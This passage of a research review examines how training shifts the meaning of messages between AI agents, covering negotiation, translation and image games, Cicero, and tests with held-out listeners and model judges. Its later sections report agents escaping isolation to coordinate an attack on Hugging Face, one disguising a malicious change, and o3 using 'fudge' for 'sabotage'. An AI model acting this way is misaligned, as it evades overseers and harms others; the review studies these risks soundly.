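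When the standard agent from Chawla and colleagues negotiated with a copy of itself, the result was the opposite. The two agents kept repeating their demands until they ran out of turns, and scored only 1.07 points each on average. Two stubborn negotiators would fail in the same way. A private vocabulary is a poor explanation for this failure, because a copy would share any unusual way of using words.

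If an agent succeeds with a copy of itself but fails with people, that is better evidence that the copies share a private convention, but the convention may not be about what words mean. For example, both copies might follow a rule that whoever speaks first gets the hats. A person who didn't know the rule would keep arguing, even if they understood every message.

The size of the deficit also doesn't show whether a meaning has shifted. In the 2017 experiment, the imitation agent reached 11.4 percentage points fewer deals with people than with a copy of itself, even before any self-play. The difference grew to 22.6 points with reinforcement learning and to 37.2 when rollouts were added, so results with the simulated partner increasingly overstated how well the agents would do with people. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, could identify the reversed proposals because, as in the translation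 game, they knew the intended content and could compare each proposal with the split the players had just discussed.

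## Training methods that try to keep words tied to their human meanings

Attempts to prevent language drift also test its causes, because researchers change one part of the training, keep the rest, and see which kind of drift stops. For example, adding a language-model reward to the translation game restored full stops and determiners but few content words, so lost fluency and lost content may need different remedies. Other methods keep the reward the same and change what the speaker practises between games or which listeners it plays with. A few prevent the reward from affecting the wording.

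### Rehearsing human examples

The 2017 negotiation agent returned to human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, named this family of methods supervised self-play and compared several versions of it. A common version adds the two goals together and minimises

L_task + α · L_human

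where L_task measures failure at the game, L_human measures how improbable the agent finds the messages in a set of human examples, and α sets how much the rehearsal counts.

Each human example pairs a message with the situation it describes, so rehearsing these examples can preserve meaning as well as grammar. In the translation game, the examples are French sentences with their English translations. A speaker that starts to translate "enfant" as "punk" is penalized whenever a rehearsed pair translates it as "child".

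Lowe and colleagues describe the method as a search for a language that fits the human examples and lets the agents win the game. In a toy game with a million possible objects, they found that agents needed the fewest human examples when they used all of them before self-play. Results from a smaller game with ten words suggest why. Agents that had first learned four of the words from human examples made sensible predictions for four others during self-play. When self-play came first, the human examples corrected only the words they covered.

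Agents can still develop private habits under the two constraints. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents on the same 10,000 image captions from different random starting points. The agents often disagreed about an image, and they did slightly better with their own training partners than with others.

The multi-task speakers in the image-description experiments also kept training on human captions during self-play, yet the listeners trained with them still outscored human listeners by more than 20 points. Training on human captions teaches a speaker which captions fit an image, but it doesn't teach the speaker to choose the one that helps a person when several fit.

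### Learning from a briefly trained copy

Seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues proposed, doesn't reuse the human examples after pretraining. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener. The copied speaker is the "teacher" and the original is the "student".
2. Train the teacher and the copied listener together on the task for a limited number of steps.
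3. Have the teacher write a message for each of many situations, taking its most probable word at every step.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Freeze the student and train its own listener to understand it.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner who hears only some of the language picks up its regular patterns more easily than its exceptions. Lu and colleagues hoped that a student with little time to imitate would likewise learn the regular English in the teacher's messages and miss the oddities the teacher had just acquired.

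They first tried this in a toy game. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, which gives 3,125 objects. The vocabulary has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and the speaker describes an object with five words. They pretrained the agents on only 10 objects, because with more examples the agents solved the game in the intended language and there was no drift to study. They used another 30 objects for self-play and the rest for testing.

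The language score is the share of the speaker's words that match the intended language. The task score is the share of properties the listener gets right. If the speaker uses the wrong word for one of the five properties and the listener still recovers all five, the language score for that object is 80% and the task score is 100%.

Both scores started at about 65%. Plain joint training and supervised self-play raised both, but the task score finished above the language score each time, so the listener was reconstructing some objects from wrong words. Seeded iterated learning finished higher on both scores than either of the other methods. All three methods reached a task score of 100% on the 30 training objects, so it was again impossible to tell from training success which agents had kept the language.

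In this game, a random string of five words is as grammatical as a correct one, so the results concern only semantic drift. Lu and colleagues also tracked the words used for one property value and saw a neighbouring word gradually replace the correct one.

### Better fluency without better meaning

Lu and colleagues used the French–English–German translation game to test with real sentences. Their speaker learned from corrections traced back from the listener's German through the English message, rather than from a reward by trial and error. They measured fluency by the messages' negative log-likelihood under a language model trained on photo captions, where lower is more fluent. To measure meaning, they gave each English message to a separate image-matching model, which had to pick the right photograph from 20 (5% by chance).

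| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood | Right photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Plain joint training | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5 |
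| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7 |

Lu and colleagues write that plain joint training raised German BLEU by 11.32 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2, but their full results, shown here, put the English loss at about 15 points. The 10.2 figure may be a slip, since it matches the loss for supervised self-play with α = 0.1. Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and kept the English score where it had started.

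Its messages also became more fluent. Lu and colleagues report an 11% improvement, though the figures in the table put it closer to 14%. But the image-matching model was no better at finding the photograph than before training, so the method preserved the measured link between message and image without strengthening it.

Supervised self-play with α = 1 showed the opposite pattern, with fluency slightly worse than at the start and image matching almost 2 points better. It therefore ranks above seeded iterated learning on image matching but below it on fluency. Image matching covers only part of meaning, so a small advantage on it doesn't establish that one method preserves meaning better in general.

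Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences. When people could see the French, they preferred each method's output to the pretrained speaker's 60% of the time. When the French was hidden, they preferred the pretrained speaker's output to that of supervised self-play 69% of the time and to that of seeded iterated learning 59% of the time. Without the French, they could judge how fluent the English was but not how well it matched the source. The researchers caution that their sample was too small to rank these three speakers, although people clearly disliked the output of plain joint training. The participants judged translations but didn't act on them, so the study didn't test whether people would misread the messages in use.

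### What the imitation step removes

Several checks suggest that imitation filters the language. In most cycles, the student's messages were more fluent than those of the teacher it had just copied. In the toy game, a teacher that trained for too long had drifted before the student copied it, while one that trained too briefly had learned little worth passing on.

Lu and colleagues expected a student to also pick up the teacher's drift if it imitated the teacher for too long. This didn't happen when the student saw only the teacher's most probable words. When they trained it to match all of the teacher's word probabilities, longer imitation lowered the language score, evidently because the probabilities of the less likely words reflected some of the drift.

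They then stopped the method after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with plain joint training. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German kept improving, so the method had held back the speaker's drift only while it was in use.

This filter can miss a consistent change of meaning. If a teacher has swapped "child" and "dog" everywhere, its messages are as regular as before, so a student will learn the new senses as easily as the old ones. The method's best protection against this is probably that each teacher starts from a student that still uses the English senses and trains only briefly.

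The GPT-3.5 negotiator that reversed its proposals had also learned by imitating its own successful dialogues. But it didn't go through the teacher-and-student cycle of seeded iterated learning, so it isn't a direct test of that method.

### Combining rehearsal and imitation

A few months later the same group ran the two methods for longer and reported the results in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. Supervised self-play's English score held for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. A larger α delayed the collapse but also lowered the German score. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its speaker gave lower probabilities to the human-written English captions.

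The combined method changes only the teacher's training. The teacher minimises L_task + α · L_human, so it trains on human translations and the game at the same time. This prevented the late collapse and produced the highest English BLEU of the methods compared, with a German score similar to the others. The speaker also predicted human translations better than under seeded iterated learning alone, though not as well as under supervised self-play.

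To find the cause of the collapse, the researchers compared the directions in which the two goals pushed the speaker's parameters. These directions were unrelated for most of the training, but they began to oppose each other when English BLEU collapsed. The human examples came from talks and the game used photo captions, which may explain the conflict. Under the combined method, the two directions never opposed each other and the BLEU score held. This is a correlation, and the researchers say the exact mechanism is unclear.

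Adding human translations directly to the student's training data was unstable, and even the best mixture performed worse than the combined method. So the outcome depends on where in the cycle the human examples are introduced, as well as on whether the agents see them at all.

### More than one task

A private use of a word may work in one game and fail in another. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) proves that training on several tasks can eliminate semantic drift in a simple signalling game. The paper also tests the idea in a strategy game where one agent writes orders and another carries them out.

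The researchers recorded what the second agent did after an order to build a particular unit. For each kind of unit, they estimated the probability that the agent built something else, then added up these probabilities to measure the mismatch between orders and actions. The total was about a third lower when the agents had trained on three versions of the game (1.98) than when they had trained on one (2.98). Some drift remained, perhaps because three versions of one game still have much in common.

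### Held-out listeners

A more direct test for a private convention is to give the messages to a new listener that knows the ordinary meanings of the words but hasn't learned the convention. This listener should understand messages that work because of their ordinary meaning, but will fail on those that depend on how the training partner interprets particular words.

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, used this test with simple pictures of coloured shapes. The speaker described one of three pictures, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time. The researchers trained all the listeners beforehand on correct captions and kept them fixed. The speaker and listener had either the 15 tokens used in the captions or the roughly 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

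| Vocabulary | Training listener, new pictures (%) | Held-out listener, new pictures (%) | Speaker's tokens that occur in the captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94 | 36 | 1 |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker did very well on pictures it had never seen as long as the listener stayed the same, but the held-out listener did barely better than guessing. A team that tested only on new pictures would have wrongly concluded that the speaker had learned to describe them.

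Almost none of the speaker's tokens had occurred in the training of the listener it was trained with. An ideal listener would have been uncertain about them, but this one made confident choices, and the speaker learned which tokens produced which choice. The two hadn't formed a convention together, because the listener hadn't adapted to the speaker. Another listener would respond to the same tokens in its own arbitrary way.

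A person would have seen at once that these messages were nonsense. The 10-point difference with the small vocabulary is harder to notice because every token is an ordinary word for describing shapes. A generally poor held-out listener is unlikely to explain the difference, since all the listeners scored at least 92% on correct captions they had not trained on. The speaker had probably learned to exploit some of its training listener's quirks even with familiar words, though some of its messages may simply have been clumsy.

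### Listeners that know when they are unsure

A listener is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Wang and colleagues tried to improve calibration by replacing the single listener with the average of several:

L(t | u) = (1/n) · Σ Lʲ(t | u)

where Lʲ(t | u) is the probability that listener j gives to picture t after message u, and n is the number of listeners. The listeners had trained on different examples and started from different random values. They agreed about ordinary captions but not about nonsense.

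Suppose three listeners hear a nonsense message, and each assigns 98% probability to a different picture and 1% to each of the other two. Their average is 33% for every picture, so the message doesn't help the speaker. If they all read "red circle" the same way, their average for that picture stays at 98%. This gives the speaker a reason to use words the listeners agree on.

As the researchers increased the group from 1 to 30 listeners, the speaker's success rate with held-out listeners approached its rate with the training listeners. The share of the speaker's tokens that occurred in the captions rose from 1% to about 48%. The researchers also tried a substitute that needed less compute, in which they randomly switched off parts of one listener to imitate a varied group. This didn't help, because the variants came from the same network and still gave high confidence to the same nonsensical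 messages.

With the group of 30, the speaker still took about half its tokens from outside the captions and often repeated the relevant ones. Held-out listeners could interpret its messages, but it had not learned to write good English. Wang and colleagues did not test the messages on people, so they could not measure whether people would draw the same conclusions from them.

Averaging works only if the listeners make different mistakes. Suppose circles were brighter than squares in all the training pictures, and every listener learned to treat "circle" partly as "bright". A speaker could then call a bright square a circle. Thirty training listeners would confidently pick the right picture, and so would a held-out listener trained on the same pictures, but a person would be misled. A shared bias like this may explain the result of the crossed experiment with video frames, where both models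 relied on CLIP.

A held-out listener is therefore better at revealing a private convention than at ruling one out. If it fails on fluent messages that the training partner understands, the partner is probably relying on something other than their ordinary meaning. If it succeeds, the messages may still depend on a bias the models share. Success across listeners with different designs and training data is more informative, but only tests with human listeners show what a person would understand.

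### Separating the decision from the wording

Another approach stops the reward from changing sentences at all. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) divides a negotiating agent into three parts. A rule-based parser turns each incoming message into a rough label, such as "propose, price 150". A manager, the only part that reinforcement learning changes, chooses the label of the reply. A generator then finds a sentence that a person wrote for a similar label and context, and fills in the price.

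He and colleagues compared this agent with one that learned to choose every word. Crowd workers negotiated with both agents in the item-division game and in a new game about the price of goods advertised on Craigslist, a classified-advertising website. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how reasonably human their partner's behaviour was. Both reward-trained agents in the table learned to maximise their own gain.

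| Partner | Rating, Craigslist | Deals, Craigslist (%) | Rating, items | Deals, items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91 | 4.6 | 78 |
| Reward changes words | 1.7 | 31 | 1.7 | 33 |
| Reward changes labels | 2.8 | 22 | 2.8 | 38 |
| Imitated labels, with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 75 | 4.2 | 72 |

The agent that learned word by word became repetitive, and its three most common sentences made up 81.6% of what it wrote in the Craigslist game. This was a harsh test of word-level learning because the researchers had left out the rehearsal of human dialogues that the 2017 agent used. Protecting the sentences led to higher ratings in both games.

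Protecting the sentences did not restore the number of deals. The agent still reached an agreement in only 22% of Craigslist games, because it had learned to repeat its demand and refuse to compromise. He et al. trace this to the artificial partner used in training, which often gave in after a few turns, whereas people became annoyed. An agent that followed hand-written rules for making concessions reached far more deals. This is further evidence that hard bargaining, rather than damaged English, can explain much of the failure with people.

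Protected sentences can also convey the wrong thing. In one Craigslist conversation, an agent was buying a fitness tracker advertised with two bands. When the seller mentioned a black band and a white one, the agent replied, "i see, so you bought an extra one by mistake?" The sentence is fluent and has the right general form, a question, but it implies an accident that nobody had mentioned, and the seller had to correct it. The label didn't cover that implication, so the system couldn't check it.

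The choice of labels could become a code. If two agents with this design learned together, they might ask about an item's condition only when they were willing to pay more. Every question would still be a genuine one in a human sentence, but a human seller would miss the signal. He and colleagues kept the partner fixed while the agent learned, so their experiment doesn't test this.

### Plans and messages in Diplomacy

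Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, makes a similar separation in a much harder setting. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players can break their promises, but a joint attack fails if the allies misunderstand each other.

Cicero has a planning module that predicts what the other players will do and chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). These planned moves are the message's "intent". A 2.7-billion-parameter language model writes a message from the intent, the state of the board and the conversation so far. Filters then reject messages that look like mistakes.

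The language model learned from messages that people wrote in about 40,000 games. Self-play trained the planning module, with a KL penalty for departing too far from human moves. Because self-play did not train the wording, the agents had no chance to develop a private use of a word by rewarding each other for it.

To train the language model, the researchers had to label each human message with an intent, which they defined as the moves that both players would most probably make if the conversation ended there. They inferred these moves with a model trained on conversations that seemed truthful, rather than using the moves people played, because players lie and change their minds. On a small test set, the model's labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

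Experts then judged messages written for 126 game situations, before any filtering. The last column gives the perplexity of human messages under each model.

| What the language model receives | Fits the board (%) | Fits the plan (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9 | 76.2 | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84.1 | 83.3 | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3 | 92.9 | 7.70 |

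Giving the model information about the board raised the share of messages consistent with the board by 22 percentage points but lowered perplexity by only 1%. Most of the words in a message can be predicted without knowing where the armies are, but a message that gets their positions wrong is useless to an ally.

Even with the intent as input, about 7% of the messages contradicted or failed to fit the plan. To catch these, one filter checks whether a message makes the intended moves seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of the bad ones while rejecting 24% of all messages. If both tests were typical of real play, about 170 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent, or roughly 3%, would still have clashed with its plan. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally contradicted its own plans.

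A message could also mislead without any mistake in its wording. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message and played the latest version, so an ally who correctly understood an earlier promise might still have been wrong about the move. Another filter removed messages likely to hurt Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack, so reward influenced which messages the other players saw even though it didn't train the wording.

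Cicero played 40 games against people and scored more than twice their average. Its messages were good enough for strong play, but a high score can come from skilful moves as well as from being understood. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examines the communication more directly by translating the moves promised or proposed in each message into a formal notation and comparing them with the moves players submit. This can identify broken promises and show whether the recipient changed course. But a broken promise may be a lie, a change of plan or a badly worded message, so to identify a shift in meaning, researchers would also need to know what the recipient understood.

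### Methods and kinds of drift

Most of these results come from small systems, and even Cicero's language model is small by current standards. A stronger language model might keep to ordinary meanings more reliably, but it might also find subtler codes, so we can't assume these effects would be the same size in current agents. In the table, "untested" means the comparisons described for that method did not measure that kind of drift.

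| Method | Structural drift | Semantic drift | Pragmatic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-play | Fluency close to its starting level at α = 1 | English BLEU and image matching held at α = 1; BLEU collapsed in longer training | Joint-human gaps of 21 and 23 points remained in the image game |
| Seeded iterated learning | Fluency improved | English BLEU and image matching stayed level | Untested |
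| Combined method | Fluency improved | Highest English BLEU, with no late collapse | Untested |
| Training on several tasks | Untested | Mismatch between orders and actions fell by a third | Untested |
| Group of fixed listeners | Repetition remained | Held-out listeners understood far more | Untested with people |
| Labels with human sentences | Reward could not alter the sentences | Untested | Untested; people rated behaviour, not understanding |
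| Cicero's intents and filters | Filter caught 83% of nonsense in a test | 93% of unfiltered messages fitted the plan | Untested; experts judged the messages, not what recipients understood |

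## Messages between large language model agents in 2025 and 2026

Teams of agents built on large language models usually exchange ordinary prose, so researchers often assume that people can follow what the agents are doing. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation in Smart Manufacturing*, review ways of adding language models to multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) in factories. They say natural-language messages have the practical benefit that a human supervisor can read them "without an additional decoding step", but add that a readable message may still not explain what produced an action. The experiments with small models raise the more basic problem that the supervisor may misunderstand what the message says.

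*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems whose agents pass each other internal states, calls a natural-language message "immediately readable by humans". Any English sentence is easier to read than a list of thousands of numbers from inside a model. But Liu also warns that when agents disagree about their roles or background knowledge, the receiver may be unable to recover what a message meant. A human reader could misunderstand it for the same reasons.

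### Agents that are only prompted

Many systems prompt their agents without training them further. Each agent receives instructions and the conversation so far, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. These systems lack the loop that gave "undamaged" its private use in the warehouse, because no update makes a successful wording more probable in later conversations. The agents can still adapt within a conversation, since they read the earlier messages before writing the next one.

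*From Signals to Structure* (2026) gives an example with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini in which one agent sends a short code for one of eight objects, and the other picks the object from four candidates. The agents appear to have developed their codes by remembering earlier rounds, not through training. The codes had only partial structure, which varied from run to run, and the sender sometimes reused a code. Most conditions ran only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often a particular kind of code develops. They also don't show whether people would misread English sentences from such agents.

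A convention that forms this way is easier to recover than one formed in training, because the prompts, stored memories and full transcript contain everything the agents adapted to during the conversation.

Prompted agents can also misunderstand each other. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* describes "semantic drift," in which an agent compresses its internal state into a sentence and the next agent reconstructs a slightly different state from it. Different states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't always tell which one the sender was in. The paper argues that these errors add up over many turns. They don't have to, since agents can ask questions and correct each other. Semantic drift also makes agents lose an understanding they shared, which is almost the reverse of joint training, where they develop one that outsiders lack.

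### Teams trained together on reward

Some researchers now train language models together, which is much closer to the small-model experiments. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt describe five such projects. In one, MAPoRL, several models answer a question separately and then discuss it over several turns. They share a reward from a verifier that scores both the answer and the discussion. In another, MAGRPO, models learn to write and code together from a reward for their joint result.

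The reward affects how freely the agents can change their language. A verifier that scores the discussion constrains the wording somewhat, much as a fixed listener does, though the agents might learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. A reward that depends only on whether a finished program works does not constrain the wording in this way.

Bahrpeyma and Reichelt mention no test in which people, or models from outside the team, tried to act on these agents' messages. Their review is about factory control, so they had little reason to report one, and its absence is weak evidence that nobody has run such a test. Still, published results of this kind seem scarce. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that jointly trained agents may settle on codes that are useful to them but that people can't interpret. As evidence that agents drift away from human language, it cites the 2019 translation experiment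 by Lee and colleagues, whose agents were tiny by current standards.

The closest experiment with a large model is probably the GPT-3.5 negotiation study. Self-play improved the model's scores with people, but in one version of the game it also led the model to reverse its formal proposals. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt describe work by Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), who trained agents to produce and interpret human-defined descriptions of what they observed. These agents reportedly worked better with new partners and with people than agents that had invented their own code. That comparison supports starting from human language but doesn't show whether the words kept their human meanings.

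A more direct test would replace one member of a team trained on reward with a copy of the same model from before the joint training. If the team then did worse even though its messages were fluent, a private convention could be the cause. The replacement would also lack any task skill the others had gained, so the researchers would need to check how well it did the task with plain instructions written by people. They could then give the team's messages to people and record both fluency and success, to see whether the fluency score predicted failure.

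### Testing whether two agents use a word alike

Agents can come to use a word differently even if they weren't trained together. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, imagine one agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first means any case that raises concern and the second understands only severe cases, the second will miss many cases the first wanted flagged, while both appear to follow the same policy. Two agents built from the same model can diverge this way after separate updates or under different instructions.

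Their remedy is to test words before the agents rely on them. Both agents see the same events, such as posts that a moderator might remove, and say whether a word applies to each one. They can also give a neutral answer. If they both give a definite answer on k events and contradict each other on a share p̂ of them, the method calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction:

u = [ p̂ + z²/(2k) + z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²) ) ] / (1 + z²/k)

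Here z sets the confidence level and is about 1.64 for 95%. A word passes if u is below a chosen limit and the agents gave definite answers often enough. With a limit of 5% and 100 comparisons, a word can pass with one contradiction (u is about 4.4%) but not with two (about 5.9%). For important decisions, the agents use only words that have passed.

Schoenegger and colleagues simulated two agents using six colour words. When the agents differed on some of the words, the method approved an average of 2.6 of the six. The agents contradicted each other 7.4% of the time overall but only 2.1% of the time on approved words. When the agents used words in randomly different ways, the method correctly detected the problem, but in 95 of 100 runs it left them with no approved words.

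An agent's use of a word can also change after the word has passed testing. When the researchers altered one agent's use of a word during a simulation, disagreement on the approved words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting the words and removing the altered one brought the rate back to about 2%. In a separate experiment with fine-tuned language models moderating content, restricting the agents to approved words cut disagreement by 51%.

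These tests measure whether the agents agree with each other, so they would miss a convention the agents share. If both agents call a dog a "child", they give the same answers about every picture. Researchers could detect this by having a person take the place of one agent. Even then, testing words one at a time would miss the code made from true captions, because the agents and the person would all agree that the boy has a hat. The method also works only if agents use words the same way in the test as in their tasks.

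### Reading 70,000 messages after an incident

In July 2026, investigators had to interpret messages between current agents from OpenAI's cyber-security tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave the investigators the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

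The agents wrote their messages as directory names, made of clipped English words and code names joined by underscores, rather than as fluent prose. The message that started the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for help with faulty software it was supposed to exploit. "No consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the faulty code's output, so the agent saw no way to make the attack work.

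METR found the messages and the reasoning "difficult to interpret without extensive surrounding context". The investigators first mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name, taken from the program the agent was meant to attack. They were also unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent until a fuller set of transcripts let them trace messages to their writers. In another message, one agent urges a second to risk its own task because the "oracle" will save hundreds. METR believes the word refers to information the experiment would produce, but presents this as an interpretation.

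Missing context and heavy abbreviation are enough to explain these difficulties. METR did not test whether the agents had given ordinary words new meanings, and misreading a name doesn't show that they had. Many of these messages would probably also have received low fluency scores, unlike the smooth but misleading captions in the image experiments.

The agents themselves often seemed to understand messages that had very little context. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. They also cleared up some misunderstandings openly. When one agent asked another for an attack that would work on its target, the second explained that its attack was for different software, asked for details and offered to help. Exchanges like this give an outside reader some of the context that a single message lacks.

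The incident doesn't show how joint training affects messages. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but this was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the main model involved.

### Unusual words in private reasoning

Messages between agents can usefully be compared with the reasoning a model writes for itself, although no second agent has to act on that reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, studied such reasoning with OpenAI in September 2025. According to Schoenegger and colleagues, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used words such as "fudge" to mean "sabotage". Schoenegger and colleagues call this a dialect that human auditors largely cannot interpret, but their one-sentence account does not include the passages or explain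 how the researchers inferred the meaning.

In ordinary English, fudging a figure already means falsifying it, so the change is much smaller than the one from "child" to "punk". Many readers might understand the word from context. Researchers could check by comparing what the model did after writing "fudge" with what it did after writing "sabotage". They could also show people only the reasoning and ask what they expected the model to do next.

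Schoenegger and colleagues infer that messages between agents face the same pressure towards private codes as a model's own reasoning. The comparison is closest when the agents are copies of one model. A model that rereads its own reasoning has the same weights as the writer, so it shares any unusual use of a word. A model with different training may not share that use, and the team would lose reward when the message failed.

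Sullivan and Koller offer some evidence about when reasoning is likely to drift. Before training, their Qwen model could answer about 61% of the mathematics problems, but it often went on to make up further questions. Training on reward raised its score to 79%, and about two thirds of that measured improvement came from learning to stop. The reasoning of the other two models, Llama and Gemma, became harder for other models to follow. Llama's score rose from about 8% to 23%, and Gemma's from about 3% to 12%.

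Sullivan and Koller conclude that reward changes a model's language mainly when the model has to discover new behaviour. If the same is true of agents that talk to each other, large models might keep to plain English on tasks they can already do and drift from it on tasks at the limit of their ability. But the evidence comes from three small models and one set of problems, and Qwen may differ from the others in more than its starting ability.

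They also prove that a reward for correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, while training on a fixed set of examples does. They define drift as the KL divergence of the model's output, including the final answer, from what people would write. By this definition, a model also drifts when it stops making human mistakes. If people get a problem wrong 10% of the time and the model's error rate falls towards zero, the divergence grows without limit, even if the model explains every step in clear English. The proof therefore doesn't show that a highly successful model must become unreadable.

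Models also use unusual wording when they write for people. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which an online tool translates as "Only owners can merge." A programmer who knows that "landing" a change means merging it could probably work this out, but other readers might not.

### Language models as judges

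Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask another language model whether a text makes sense. But models can read text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until people couldn't read it, though models still could with little loss. A model's understanding of such a message is therefore very little evidence that a person would understand it.

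A 2025 study by Jose, which Sullivan and Koller also describe, found that removing the illegible parts of a model's reasoning considerably harmed its performance. This suggests that the illegible text carried information the model could use. The extra words may instead have helped by giving the model more steps of computation, regardless of the words' meaning.

In Sullivan and Koller's own experiment, two kinds of reader had to guess the writer's answer from part of its reasoning. The outside readers were three small models from different families. The sibling readers had started from the same model as the writer and been trained by the same method, but in separate runs. The scores below summarise results across all the points where the researchers cut off the reasoning. A positive score means that readers guessed better from the reasoning of reward-trained models than from that of models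 trained on worked solutions.

| Model | Outside readers | Sibling readers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.02 | +0.56 |

After training on reward, Qwen's reasoning appeared much easier to follow when siblings judged it, but almost unchanged when outside readers did. A researcher who used only siblings as judges could have greatly overestimated how much the text had improved for other readers. Greater skill at mathematics doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. When Sullivan and Koller chose versions with similar accuracy, the sibling score was still +0.39 and the outside score was +0.01.

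The sibling comparison changes both the text and its readers, though. Reward-trained siblings read the reward-trained model's text, while siblings trained on worked solutions read text from the model trained that way. The reward-trained Qwen models may simply have been better at guessing answers from partial reasoning. An experiment that gave both kinds of text to both kinds of sibling could test this.

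Shared training didn't always help. Among the Llama and Gemma models, reward-trained siblings understood each other less well than siblings trained on worked solutions did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each training run had drifted in its own direction. A sibling can therefore share some of the writer's habits but misunderstand others.

Even the outside readers may not interpret messages as people would. Sullivan and Koller average over three of them because separately trained models are unlikely to have drifted in exactly the same way. As with a group of fixed listeners, though, averaging doesn't remove habits that all three share. The readers were also small, with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so they may have failed on reasoning that a person would have understood.

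METR's investigators searched and summarised the messages and transcripts using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. They found that it made errors and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had described a malicious code change in harmless-sounding terms. METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but did not compare the two on the same material. We can't tell whether using the same model caused the problem, or whether another model would have read the messages better.

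A judge can also agree with human readers on most messages and still miss the ones that people misread. Suppose 5% of a team's messages use a word in a private sense, which the judge interprets as the team intended but people misread. If the judge and the people interpret all the other messages the same way, they will agree 95% of the time, even though the judge has missed every message that people misread.
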